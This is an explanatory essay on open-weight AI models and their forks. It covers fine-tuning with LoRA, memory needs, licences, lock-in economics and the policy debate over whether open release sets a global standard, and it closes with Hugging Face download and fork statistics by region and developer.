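# Open-Weight AI Models and Their Forks: Does Openness Set the Global Standard?

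## What is an open-weight release, and what is a fork?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download, run and modify. A fork, or derivative, is a modified version that someone else makes and distributes. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Mistral have all released open-weight models, as have the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. The best of these models trail the strongest closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, by months. On December 3, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier.

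Many companies and governments believe that the most widely copied models will become the global standard, and that a country that keeps its models closed lets a rival set that standard. This claim depends on what people can do with a model's weights once they have them, which is a technical question with fairly settled answers.

### Weights, and two ways to use them

A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps, and weights, which are the numbers used in those steps. Training sets the weights. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of fragments, the model can write essays and working software. A single weight means almost nothing by itself. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026,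 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its model card.

Most people use AI models without having access to the weights. They send text to a company's machines, usually through an application programming interface (API), and get text back. The company sees each request and can filter it, change or retire the model, or close the user's account. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machine. Their prompts stay there, and nobody outside can change the model or switch it off.

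The same model is often available under both arrangements. Moonshot AI sells access to Kimi K3 through its own API and also gives away the weights, which other companies can download and use to sell access too. A person who uses an open-weight model through a hosted service can therefore be about as dependent on the host as a customer of a closed model, but can change hosts and keep the model.

### Open weights and open source

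Most of these models are not open source, though people often call them that. In software, source code is the text that programmers write and edit, and "forking" a project means copying that text and developing it separately. Weights are closer to the finished program than to its source code. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, has published a separate definition for AI. It requires four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. To provide these freedoms, the developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

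Hardly any well-known release meets that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data information that the definition requires. Kimi K3 falls short on both its data and its licence. NVIDIA, which also hosts the model, lists the size and collection method of its training data as "Undisclosed", and the licence requires some businesses to ask permission. Full releases do exist, including the OLMo models from the American institute Ai2 and a Swiss national model from a public consortium. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

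Some critics find even the official definition too weak. Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objects that it lets developers keep training data secret, although the data serves the same purpose for a neural network as source code does for ordinary software. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, argues that users of open weights get little of the transparency or control that made open-source software valuable. He is right about transparency, since nobody can audit data they cannot see, but he understates how much a recipient can change a model.

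### What a recipient can do

Running the model is the simplest use. Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for Kimi K3 gives a one-line command that starts a server on a big enough machine.

A recipient without one can compress the model. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, and quantisation rounds the weights to 8 or 4 bits, which cuts the file to roughly a half or a quarter of its size. Rounding loses some accuracy, and Google warns users of its Gemma 4 models that lower precision generally means lower capability. A developer can limit this loss by simulating the rounding during training, so that the model learns to work with the rounded weights. Google did this for Gemma 4, according to its *Gemma 4 QAT models*, and used a special format for phones to shrink the smallest version to 1 gigabyte (GB).

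A recipient can go further and fine-tune the released model, which means continuing its training on new examples, such as legal contracts or customer-service transcripts in Swahili. The released model is then called the base model. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

Merging combines forks without training. Two forks of one base model have the same layout, so anyone can average their weights position by position, or add one fork's changes to the other. The results are hard to predict, but each attempt takes very little computation.

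Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of another. The recipient puts a large number of questions to the original model and trains the new one on the answers. The new model may share none of the original's weights. Holding the weights makes distillation easier, because the recipient pays no fee per answer, has no account that a provider could close, and can see the probability of every possible next word instead of only the word chosen. People also distil closed models through their APIs.

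Finally, the recipient can republish the model. Longpre and colleagues describe a layer of intermediaries between the original developers and the end users that compresses, fine-tunes and repackages other people's models. The word "fork" therefore covers very different things. In *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset that counts forks on Hugging Face, a quantised copy that behaves almost exactly like the original and a heavily retrained model each count as one fork. Of the 134,553 forks it lists for Alibaba's Qwen models, 94,320 are adapters, small add-on files that contain only the changes.

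### Why a fork is cheap

Most weights are stored in large tables called matrices. One matrix in a mid-sized model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the numbers in every matrix and produces a new file as large as the original for the fork's maker.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a shortcut that they named low-rank adaptation. They guessed that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model itself, simple enough to write as the product of two thin matrices. The original matrix W stays frozen, and training adjusts only B and A in

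W′ = W + BA

where B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The number r is the rank, and the fork's maker chooses it. With r = 16, B and A have 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 together. That is 0.78% of the original matrix. At rank 1 the share would be 0.05%. B starts out as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the model that the developer released. When it ends, the maker can add BA into W for good, which gives a model of the same size and speed as before, or keep the adapter as a separate file and load it when needed.

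Hu and colleagues cut the training memory for GPT-3, a model of 175 billion weights that OpenAI built in 2020, from 1.2 terabytes (TB) to 350 gigabytes (GB). The file saved for each specialised version shrank from 350 GB to 35 megabytes. A company with a hundred such versions would need about 354 GB of storage instead of 35 TB.

Those savings come from using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reports better results from adapting every matrix. For Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, the lab counts 700 million adapter weights at rank 256. At rank 16, the adapter would have about 44 million weights and take up about 88 MB at 16 bits, compared with 16 GB for the model.

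A LoRA adapter is good enough for most of the jobs that people want a fork to do. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets. In reinforcement learning, where the model improves by trial and reward, even a rank-1 adapter was enough, because such training supplies little information. One run on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, yields at most 320,000 bits of right-or-wrong feedback, and the rank-1 adapter has 3 million numbers in which to store it. LoRA falls behind when the dataset contains more information than the adapter can store. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) also found that the two methods leave very different structures in the weights, so models with equal scores need not be equivalent.

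LoRA saves more memory than computation. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* guide, it uses about 67% as much computation as full fine-tuning. Memory determines who can fine-tune a model. Thinking Machines Lab reports that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model, while LoRA takes only slightly more than running it. Anyone with enough chips to run a model therefore has nearly enough to modify it with LoRA.

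With or without LoRA, a fork's maker saves the most by not paying for the original training. Mistral used 3,000 NVIDIA H200 processors to train its Large 3 model from scratch, according to its *Mistral 3* announcement. The electronics company Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2.5-Pro on 27 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text, according to akmaier's *Xiaomi at the Trillion-Parameter Table*. A specialist who fine-tunes that model on 27 million tokens, roughly two hundred books, processes a millionth as much text and keeps nearly everything the model learned from the original 27 trillion.

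### Who can run which model

The memory a model needs is roughly the number of weights times the size of each. Eight billion weights take 16 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) each and 4 GB at 4 bits. One trillion weights take 2 TB at 16 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. *Fast answer by device*, an unofficial guide, reproduces published figures for Google's Gemma 4 models that are close to these estimates. Compressed files are slightly larger than estimated because they also store scaling factors.

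| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | What can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B (about 8 billion weights) | 15 GB | 7.5 GB | 5 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.3 GB | 30.4 GB | 17.4 GB | A high-end graphics card |
| A model of 1 trillion weights (estimate) | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | Several data-centre processors |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion weights (estimate) | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | A top-end AI server |

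These figures leave out the memory a model needs for the text it is processing, which can exceed the memory its weights take up. For a small Gemma 3 model at 4 bits, the University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements* page lists 2.4 GB for the weights, plus 0.4 GB for a text of 4,000 tokens or 11.6 GB for one of 128,000.

The estimate for the large models matches real hardware. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that Mistral Large 4 has 1 trillion weights and that its compressed version runs on four NVIDIA B200 or B300 processors. The model uses only 52 billion of its weights at a time, a design called mixture of experts. This reduces the computation for each answer but does little to reduce the memory required, because any of the other weights may be needed for the next word.

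The claim that "anyone can run it" is true of the small models but only formally true of the largest. A student can run and fine-tune Gemma 4 E4B at home. A university, a hospital group, a mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal gang can run a trillion-weight model by renting processors by the hour. Everyone else will use it through a host.

### Licences, and why nobody can recall a model

Weights come with a licence. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) sorts these licences into permissive and custom. Permissive licences such as MIT (DeepSeek) and Apache 2.0 (Qwen, Gemma 4) let the recipient use, change, sell and redistribute the model, as long as the licence notice stays attached. Custom licences add conditions. For example, under Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, a company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement once it and its affiliates take in more than $20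 million over twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both rules. Other licences forbid certain uses. Separately, some governments impose legal duties on people who modify models.

These terms can be hard to enforce. Lambert notes that courts have not tested many of them and that people mostly have not followed the branding rules. In its terms for the first three generations of Gemma, Google reserved the right to restrict use remotely. That clause may support a lawsuit, but Google cannot remotely restrict a copy of the model on a disconnected machine.

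A developer that regrets releasing a closed model can quickly shut it down. If it has published the weights, deleting its download page stops only the downloads from that page. Other people copy the weights early and without any ill intent. Another user's account on Hugging Face carries a full copy of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2*, labelled as a duplicate, and a private user's account also hosts *Ling-2.6-1T*, a trillion-weight model. The developer has no legal way to recall the most permissive releases either, because Apache 2.0 describes its copyright grant as perpetual and irrevocable. It can publish a corrected version and hope that people switch, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

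### One fork, from download to laptop

Suppose a small engineering firm wants an assistant for the operators of its industrial 3D printers. The subject is realistic, as *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) covers the same field. It uses LoRA because retraining every weight of a large model has become too expensive.

The firm downloads Gemma 4 E4B, a 15 GB file, under Apache 2.0. Its engineers write a few thousand questions and answers from machine manuals and fault reports, and use them to train a rank-16 adapter, a file of tens of megabytes, on one graphics card. When they test the adapted model on questions they had held back, it confuses two alloys, so they add examples and train again. They then merge the adapter into the weights, which produces a single 15 GB file, and quantise that to about 5 GB.

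They upload this version to Hugging Face under a new name, with the licence and a note of what they changed. A workshop owner in another country finds it and opens it in LM Studio, a free desktop program for running models. LM Studio's *Gemma 4* page lists memory requirements of 4 to 19 GB, depending on the version, so the owner's existing laptop can run it. From then on, the assistant works without an internet connection. The owner has no contract with Google or the engineering firm, and neither company can see what the owner asks it.

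## Why would releasing a model set a global standard?

The workshop owner with the 3D printers picked an assistant that was free, easy to install and good enough. Advocates of open release expect millions of choices like that one to add up to a global standard. Their full argument has five premises:

1. Open models spread further than closed ones. Copies cost nothing, and they reach users whom hosted services cannot, such as a hospital that may not send patient records to another company.
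2. Builders find it hard to leave what they build on. A company that has fine-tuned a model, tested it and trained its staff on it has reasons to stay with the same maker's next version.
3. Forks carry the maker's design, values or commercial interests. A fork may run best on certain chips, avoid certain political subjects, or lead its users to the maker's paid services.
4. Whoever withholds a model loses the position to a rival. Builders who want a model they can modify will download one from another country.
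5. The benefits exceed the added risk. Closed models, earlier open models and other tools already make most misuse possible, while a release brings lower prices, more competition and more people looking for flaws.

If all five premises hold, a country should want its developers to release powerful models before a rival does. The argument depends on every premise. If builders can easily switch models, a lead in downloads lasts only until the next good release. If forks lose the maker's values, a country could supply most of the world's models and still gain little influence.

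Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States cannot beat Chinese open models with closed ones alone, because open models are often cheaper and because companies and researchers want to adapt a model and keep their data on their own systems. An American ban on open models would therefore leave the market to Chinese developers, whose models might have weaker safeguards. On this view, the dangers of open weights are a reason to release American models, since dangerous ones will circulate anyway.

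### Four meanings of "standard"

The word "standard" covers at least four things in this debate, and a release can set one of them without the others.

A standard can mean the default model, which builders use unless they have a special reason to pick another. The ATOM Project, an American campaign for open models, gives the example of scientists studying reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They have mostly used Alibaba's Qwen models, which are good at mathematics and code, although no committee chose Qwen. A release can directly produce this kind of standard if enough people like the model.

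A global standard can also mean shared tools and interfaces. On railways, a shared gauge, the distance between the rails, lets trains run from one railway onto the next. According to the economic historian Puffert, the engineer George Stephenson took his gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the coal tramways he knew near Newcastle. More than half of the world's railways now use it, although most engineers have favoured something broader. Language models do not need to be compatible with each other, since two companies can exchange text without knowing which models the other uses. But a model's file format does have to work with the program that runs it. Many programs that serve open-weight models accept requests in a format that OpenAI designed for its closed service, so a developer can set a standard interface without releasing any weights. Llama's release helped to establish llama.cpp, a free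 program that Georgi Gerganov wrote in 2023 to run Meta's model on ordinary computers, and which now also runs competing models such as Qwen and Gemma.

Politicians often use "standard" to mean the values and content in a model's outputs: what it refuses or leaves out, and how it describes a disputed event. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, calls for leading open models "founded on American values". It also directs a federal testing centre to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. But a company can download a Chinese model and retrain its answers about Taiwan before any customer sees them, and the model would still count as a Chinese default. Conversely, distillation can pass on a closed model's habits to other developers' models.

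Finally, standards bodies, regulators and legislatures adopt formal standards, and a model does not become one just by being popular. *America's AI Action Plan* treats the two separately, listing open models under domestic innovation and "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" under diplomacy. Under the plan, federal agencies are also to buy only from developers whose models are free from "top-down ideological bias", even if nobody copies those models.

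Hedlin suggests one way open models could lead to formal rules. If the United States and China both have frontier open-weight models, he argues, their promises in a safety agreement will be comparable, and China will have less reason to see American proposals as an attempt to hold back its industry. This is plausible, but it requires only that American open models be capable, not that they be the most copied.

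### How a small lead can decide a market

Economic theory supports the idea that early adoption of a technology leads to later adoption. In the 1980s the economist W. Brian Arthur studied technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them, a property called increasing returns. Puffert distinguishes two sources of increasing returns. Makers can learn from experience and improve the product or cut its cost, and users can gain directly when others use it too, as telephone owners do. An open-weight model may benefit from both. Its users report faults, write guides, and publish adapters and compressed copies, which make the model more attractive to the next user.

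In Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, buyers choose between two technologies, A and B. They arrive one at a time in random order. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose that each buyer values the preferred technology at 20 and the other at 10, a gap of 10, and that every earlier adopter adds 0.1 to the value of the technology they chose. If A has n<sub>A</sub> adopters and B has n<sub>B</sub>, a buyer who prefers B compares

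value of A = 10 + 0.1 n<sub>A</sub>

value of B = 20 + 0.1 n<sub>B</sub>

and chooses A when

n<sub>A</sub> − n<sub>B</sub> > 10 / 0.1 = 100.

Once A leads by more than 100 adopters, even people who prefer B choose A. Each of them adds to the lead and gives the next adopter even more reason to choose A, so the market is locked in. The lead needed equals the preference gap divided by the gain per adopter. With a gap of 2 and the same gain per adopter, as in Puffert's worked table, a lead of 20 is enough.

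Until then, chance decides which technology gets ahead, and A's lead rises or falls by one with each buyer, like a running count of heads minus tails. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes this as a random walk between two points of no return. From an even start, A and B are equally likely to win. If A gets 50 ahead, its chance rises to about three in four. On average, it takes about 10,000 buyers for one side to reach the decisive lead. By then the winner has roughly 5,050 adopters to the loser's 4,950, so their market shares are almost equal. After another 10,000 buyers, the winner has three quarters of the market.

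This part of the theory is the most useful to advocates of early release, because a small push at the right time can settle the outcome, while a much larger one may fail later. The winner also need not be the better technology. The Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns* gives Google's victory over Yahoo and AltaVista as an example of how a company that gets ahead, by chance or strategy, can go on to dominate its market.

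Puffert also reports an objection from two other economists, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, to a second example of Arthur's, in which all buyers have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Every buyer chooses A because it is worth more at that moment. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if the same buyers had chosen it. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that B's owner would foresee this and sell below cost at first. In this example the owner would have to make up the difference for only about 20 buyers, after which buyers would choose B without the subsidy. Puffert answers that owners and buyers often cannot foresee which technology will turn out better, especially when both are new.

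Giving away a model's weights resembles that early discount. The ATOM Project compares cheap Chinese models to subsidised exports that undercut American producers. In Liebowitz and Margolis's account, the owner recovers the loss by raising the price later, but nobody can raise the price of weights that people already have. The developer must earn the money some other way, for instance by selling hosting or keeping a later model closed.

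### How better models undo a lead

Two of Arthur's assumptions fit AI models badly. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the theory, explicitly assumes that buyers keep the technology they chose and that a technology's value depends on how many people have adopted it, not on how much time has passed. But builders can choose a different AI model for each new project, and developers release better ones every few months.

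To see how this affects a lead, suppose with the same numbers that A has locked in the market and B's maker then releases a better version.

| A's lead in adopters | Improvement B needs to win back buyers who prefer it | Improvement B needs to win every buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | more than 0 | more than 20 |
| 300 | more than 20 | more than 40 |
| 1,000 | more than 90 | more than 110 |

A's lead of 300 adopters gives it a 30-point advantage. Buyers who prefer B already give it a 10-point bonus, so B can win them back by improving by just over 20 points. To win buyers who prefer A, it must improve by just over 40. If A gains 50 adopters a month, its advantage grows by 5 points a month, and B can overtake it only by improving faster than that or by making one large jump. Lock-in therefore depends on how fast the leader gains useful adopters and how fast its rivals improve relative to it.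 If existing users can also switch, the lead shrinks as they leave.

So far, leading open models have not kept their position for long. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) describes how the default choice has shifted since 2023 from Mistral's models to Meta's Llama to Qwen. Lambert and Brand observe that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people who use open models tend to pick the best one. Arthur's model would predict this if quality counted for much more than the number of earlier adopters. Qwen, however, has kept its position through several generations of models. This may be because its maker kept releasing good models or because its existing adopters helped, and download counts alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

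Shared tools weaken lock-in further. In the example, an adopter of A adds 0.1 to A and nothing to B. But if that adopter improves a program like llama.cpp, B's users benefit too. If nine tenths of each gain spills over to the other model, one more adopter of A improves A's position relative to B by only 0.01, and the decisive lead rises from 100 to 1,000. If the whole gain spilled over, no lead would be decisive. Arthur points out that two technologies can also keep sharing a market when the benefits of further adoption level off. Those benefits seem likely to level off for a model that already has thousands of guides and adapters.

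Releasing a model could still have lasting influence, but probably more through the tools and interfaces that many generations of models can share than through any one model. A developer that releases a strong model every few months might stay the default for years, but it would have to win that position again with each release.

### Who has made the claim, and what they gain

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known version of this claim in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. In his essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he compared open models to Linux, the free operating system that displaced closed versions of Unix, and described the release as a step towards open-source AI becoming "the industry standard". He meant a default model with tools built around it, and argued that those tools would not develop if Meta were the only company using Llama.

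Meta had commercial reasons to want this. It earns its money from advertising and did not depend on selling access to models. Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid relying on a competitor's closed platform, as Meta's apps had relied on Apple's. He argued that a release would not give away much, because competition would keep any model's lead over the next best one small. That is a good reason not to fear releasing a model, but it also makes it less likely that one release can fix a standard for long. By November 2025, the ATOM Project listed Meta among the companies contributing less than before.

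In the introduction to its Action Plan of July 2025, the US government wrote, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints the introduction with comments from the think tank's researchers. The claim is about countries, and the ecosystem includes chips, data centres and closed models, so a country could have the largest one and release very little. The government makes a weaker claim about open models, which "could become global standards in some areas of business" and in academic research, and concludes that they have "geostrategic value". It promises a supportive environment for them but leaves the decision about release to each developer.

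The US government hopes to gain foreign users for American technology. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) criticizes this aim in its title, but also describes the plan's support for open models as surprising and a possible opportunity for middle powers such as Britain. Customers who download a model's weights are less dependent on its supplier than those who rent a closed model, so open release is an odd policy for a government that wants foreign users to be dependent.

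The ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) began its campaign in August 2025 and is mainly concerned with research. It argues that the country whose models scientists study gains "mindshare" and a subtle kind of soft power, and that the United States should act before "stronger habits" form around Chinese models. It calls for several American laboratories with at least 10,000 leading processors each. The supporters it lists include the heads of Hugging Face and Ai2 and a research director at NVIDIA. They know the field well, and their organisations stand to benefit from more spending on open models.

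In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and American companies began to worry that the U.S. government might restrict open weights. On July 24 a group of them published a joint statement. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) shows it with 25 signatories. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 the next day, including OpenAI. By August 3, the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 names, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

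The signatories write that American leadership depends on "a strong, open ecosystem that diffuses into every sector", and they warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". They don't mention China or use the word "standard", but their warning is a milder version of the premise about rivals. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace, but argue that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too.

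The signatories' point about lock-in contradicts the standard-setting argument. They recommend open weights because customers do not want to become "locked into a single provider". But if open weights protect customers from lock-in, they also make it harder for the United States, or anyone else, to keep those customers. An advocate could reply that builders may be free to change hosts and still depend on one family of models, or on American chips and software, but the signatories do not develop that reply.

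Many of the signatories make money whichever model dominates. Shepard (2026) notes that wider adoption of open models would increase sales of NVIDIA's chips. Cloud companies can sell computing time for any model, and Hugging Face gains from more uploads and downloads. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the most prominent absentees on the first day, sell leading closed models and would gain most from a crackdown. Two of them had signed within days. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the statement mainly as an attempt to prevent US government restrictions. That reading fits the text better than a theory of global standards does.

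Sun Zhanqing (2026), a researcher at the think tank IPP, sees America's turn towards open models as part of a global contest with China. His essay, *美国AI“开源”转向，背后是一场应对中国崛起的“双轨竞争”*, describes a "dual-track" strategy in which closed American models keep the lead in capability and earn the profits, while open ones compete for developers, markets and industry standards. Sun argues that one aim is to stop Chinese models from becoming the de facto standard in the open ecosystem. He credits competition from Chinese developers with hastening the change. That account suits those developers, who gain users and prestige when others treat their models as the ones to beat.

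Sun notes that data centres brought in $193.7 billion of NVIDIA's $215.9 billion in revenue in its 2026 financial year, about nine tenths. Fine-tuning Qwen takes processors, as fine-tuning an American model does, so NVIDIA can profit from the spread of open models without an American one becoming the default. Sun also reports an objection from Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, that open models slow AI down by cutting into the profits that leading companies need for research. The objection is a serious one if those profits do pay for the next generation of models, but Ball works for a company whose profits are at stake.

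Sun expects the contest to depend on whose models, tools, infrastructure and rules become the default foundation for innovation worldwide. A country can compete directly over models by publishing weights. To win on infrastructure or rules, it would also need to sell chips and data centres abroad and persuade other governments to adopt its terms.

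## How widely have open models and their forks spread, and whose are they?

Chinese developers make most of the open-weight models that people download, modify and run. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has more forks than any other model family. Closed models still earn most of the money. These findings come from counts of downloads, forks, scientific papers and tokens, each of which misses much of what people do with AI models.

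### Who leads in downloads

Lambert and Brand track Hugging Face downloads of about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT appeared. They leave out image generators and the small models that search programs use to compare texts. They assign each model to the region where its developer is headquartered.

| Region | Total downloads by March 2025 | Total downloads by March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
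| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads at the end of July 2025. By March 2026 Qwen had 942 million downloads, about four fifths of the Chinese total and twice as many as Meta's Llama. In February 2026 alone, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, more than double the combined figure for the next eight developers.

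Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion weights, account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. Six versions of Qwen3, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, NVIDIA and OpenAI combined. DeepSeek is strongest in large models. It has 47% of downloads among models with more than 250 billion weights, the only size class in which Qwen has no clear lead over it.

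### What a download measures

Hugging Face's download counts don't show how many people use a model. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* explains that the site counts requests for a designated file, such as a model's configuration file, so that a model split into fifty pieces isn't counted fifty times. But the count includes requests that only check the file without fetching it, and it doesn't separate people from programs. A company whose software fetches a model for an automatic test every hour adds 24 downloads a day. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for serving models, whose tests download Meta's tiny OPT-125M, a model hardly anyone uses for anything else.

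Hugging Face's download counts barely reflect some very heavy use. A bank can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and run it for 50,000 employees, and Hugging Face will record one download. Cloud companies also keep their own copies, and some people download models from other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

Automatic tests mostly use small models because these are cheap to run, so Qwen's lead in downloads probably overstates its lead in use, though nobody knows by how much. Lambert and Brand acknowledge this but say that all the other usage data they have found show the same trends.

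The ranking can change completely depending on which models are counted. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports that Alibaba announced in August 2026 that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. Lambert and Brand had counted less than a third as many over more than two years. Rai compares Alibaba's figure with Hugging Face's 2026 totals of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. These numbers may not be comparable, because Alibaba supplied the first and Hugging Face supplied the other two.

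The kind of language model that governments argue about accounts for a small share of downloads on Hugging Face. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's own report on January to August, attributes 83% of all-time downloads to models with under 1 billion weights and 1% to those with over 100 billion. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts sentences into numbers for search, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. Of the 25 most-downloaded models, 13 date from 2022 and none from 2026.

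According to Interconnects, Lambert and Brand's newsletter, OpenAI came first in a count by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation because the count included GPT-2, a 2019 model that nobody would now choose for serious work. Google's totals come largely from old text classifiers and image models. Qwen's totals are distorted too, because one of its most popular small models shows sudden spikes of more than 10 million downloads. Lambert and Brand filtered out such spikes in their data up to July 2025, but not in the data they have collected since.

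### From Mistral to Llama to Qwen

Forks give a better idea of what builders prefer, because making one involves choosing a base model and doing some work on it. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the base model in a tag. Lambert and Brand use these tags to calculate each developer's share of new forks every month. They exclude forks with five or fewer downloads and copies merely converted to run on home computers.

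France's Mistral led first, with 57% of new forks in December 2023, thanks to Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July, and its share reached 44% in August. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 that September and began to take share from both companies. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell to 11%. The leader changed twice in little more than two years, which suggests that lock-in was weak.

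The regional shares reflect the shares of these three companies. Europe's share of new forks fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026, while China's reached 70%. Qwen alone had 69% of new forks, so all other Chinese developers together had about one percentage point.

Qwen's share may have been unusually high in February 2026, because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand report that since May 2025 Qwen has typically had 40% or more, and Llama and Google's Gemma about 10% each. Meta and Google kept those shares while releasing few models, so some builders evidently stay with models they already know.

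Total downloads reflected Llama's decline later than new forks did, because a cumulative total never falls when users leave. Llama took the lead in total downloads in early 2025, months after its share of new forks had peaked, and kept it until Qwen passed it that September. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one API, Meta's share of the tokens processed by each month's ten most-used open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, even as its total downloads kept growing. A few customers may have kept using Meta models outside the top ten.

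### Forks of forks, and the people who repackage them

Hugging Face's own count of forks is larger because it includes more kinds of copy. Its August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, lists 151,448 forks of Qwen, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models, and 82,506 for Google's. People added 180 to 210 Qwen forks a day during the first seven months of the year, which amounts to more than a quarter of the Qwen total. Rai reports that Alibaba's figure is more than 300,000. None of these counts separates useful forks, such as a medical assistant, from failed experiments or forks whose makers removed the safeguards.

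Most forks have almost no users. According to The AI Wire, 85.6% of the 2.96 million models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total, while 1.5% of all models account for 99.2% of downloads. A base model with 100,000 forks may therefore owe most of its influence to a few hundred of them.

Outsiders also do much of the distribution of popular models. Hugging Face lists 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp reads. Alibaba published only 54 of them, so someone who runs Qwen on a laptop probably downloaded it from another publisher.

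Longpre and colleagues give these intermediaries much more attention, so their picture of the market looks different. They studied 851,000 models of every kind, including image and speech models, from June 2020 to August 2025. Hugging Face's internal records let them count at most one download per user per day. They dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, and in most of their results they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, to keep old models in forgotten software from dominating the counts. Their finding that fewer downloads now go to models with disclosed training data comes from a smaller sample of 2,875 popular models that annotators checked by hand.

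Unaffiliated individuals had 33.8% of downloads of models that appeared between August 2024 and August 2025, and international or online groups had 23.8%. China had 17.1% and the United States 15.8%. The largest single account, with 16.4%, belonged to the LM Studio community, which mostly compresses and repackages other people's models. DeepSeek's own account had 9.6% and Qwen's had 4.6%.

These figures evidently credit whoever uploaded the file. If a volunteer compresses a Qwen model and 1,000 people download the result, the volunteer gets 1,000 downloads and Alibaba gets none. Longpre and colleagues also charted the market over time by crediting the original developer, which would give Alibaba all 1,000. Even then, the share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty rose from about 20% to more than half, partly because so many people were sharing image models.

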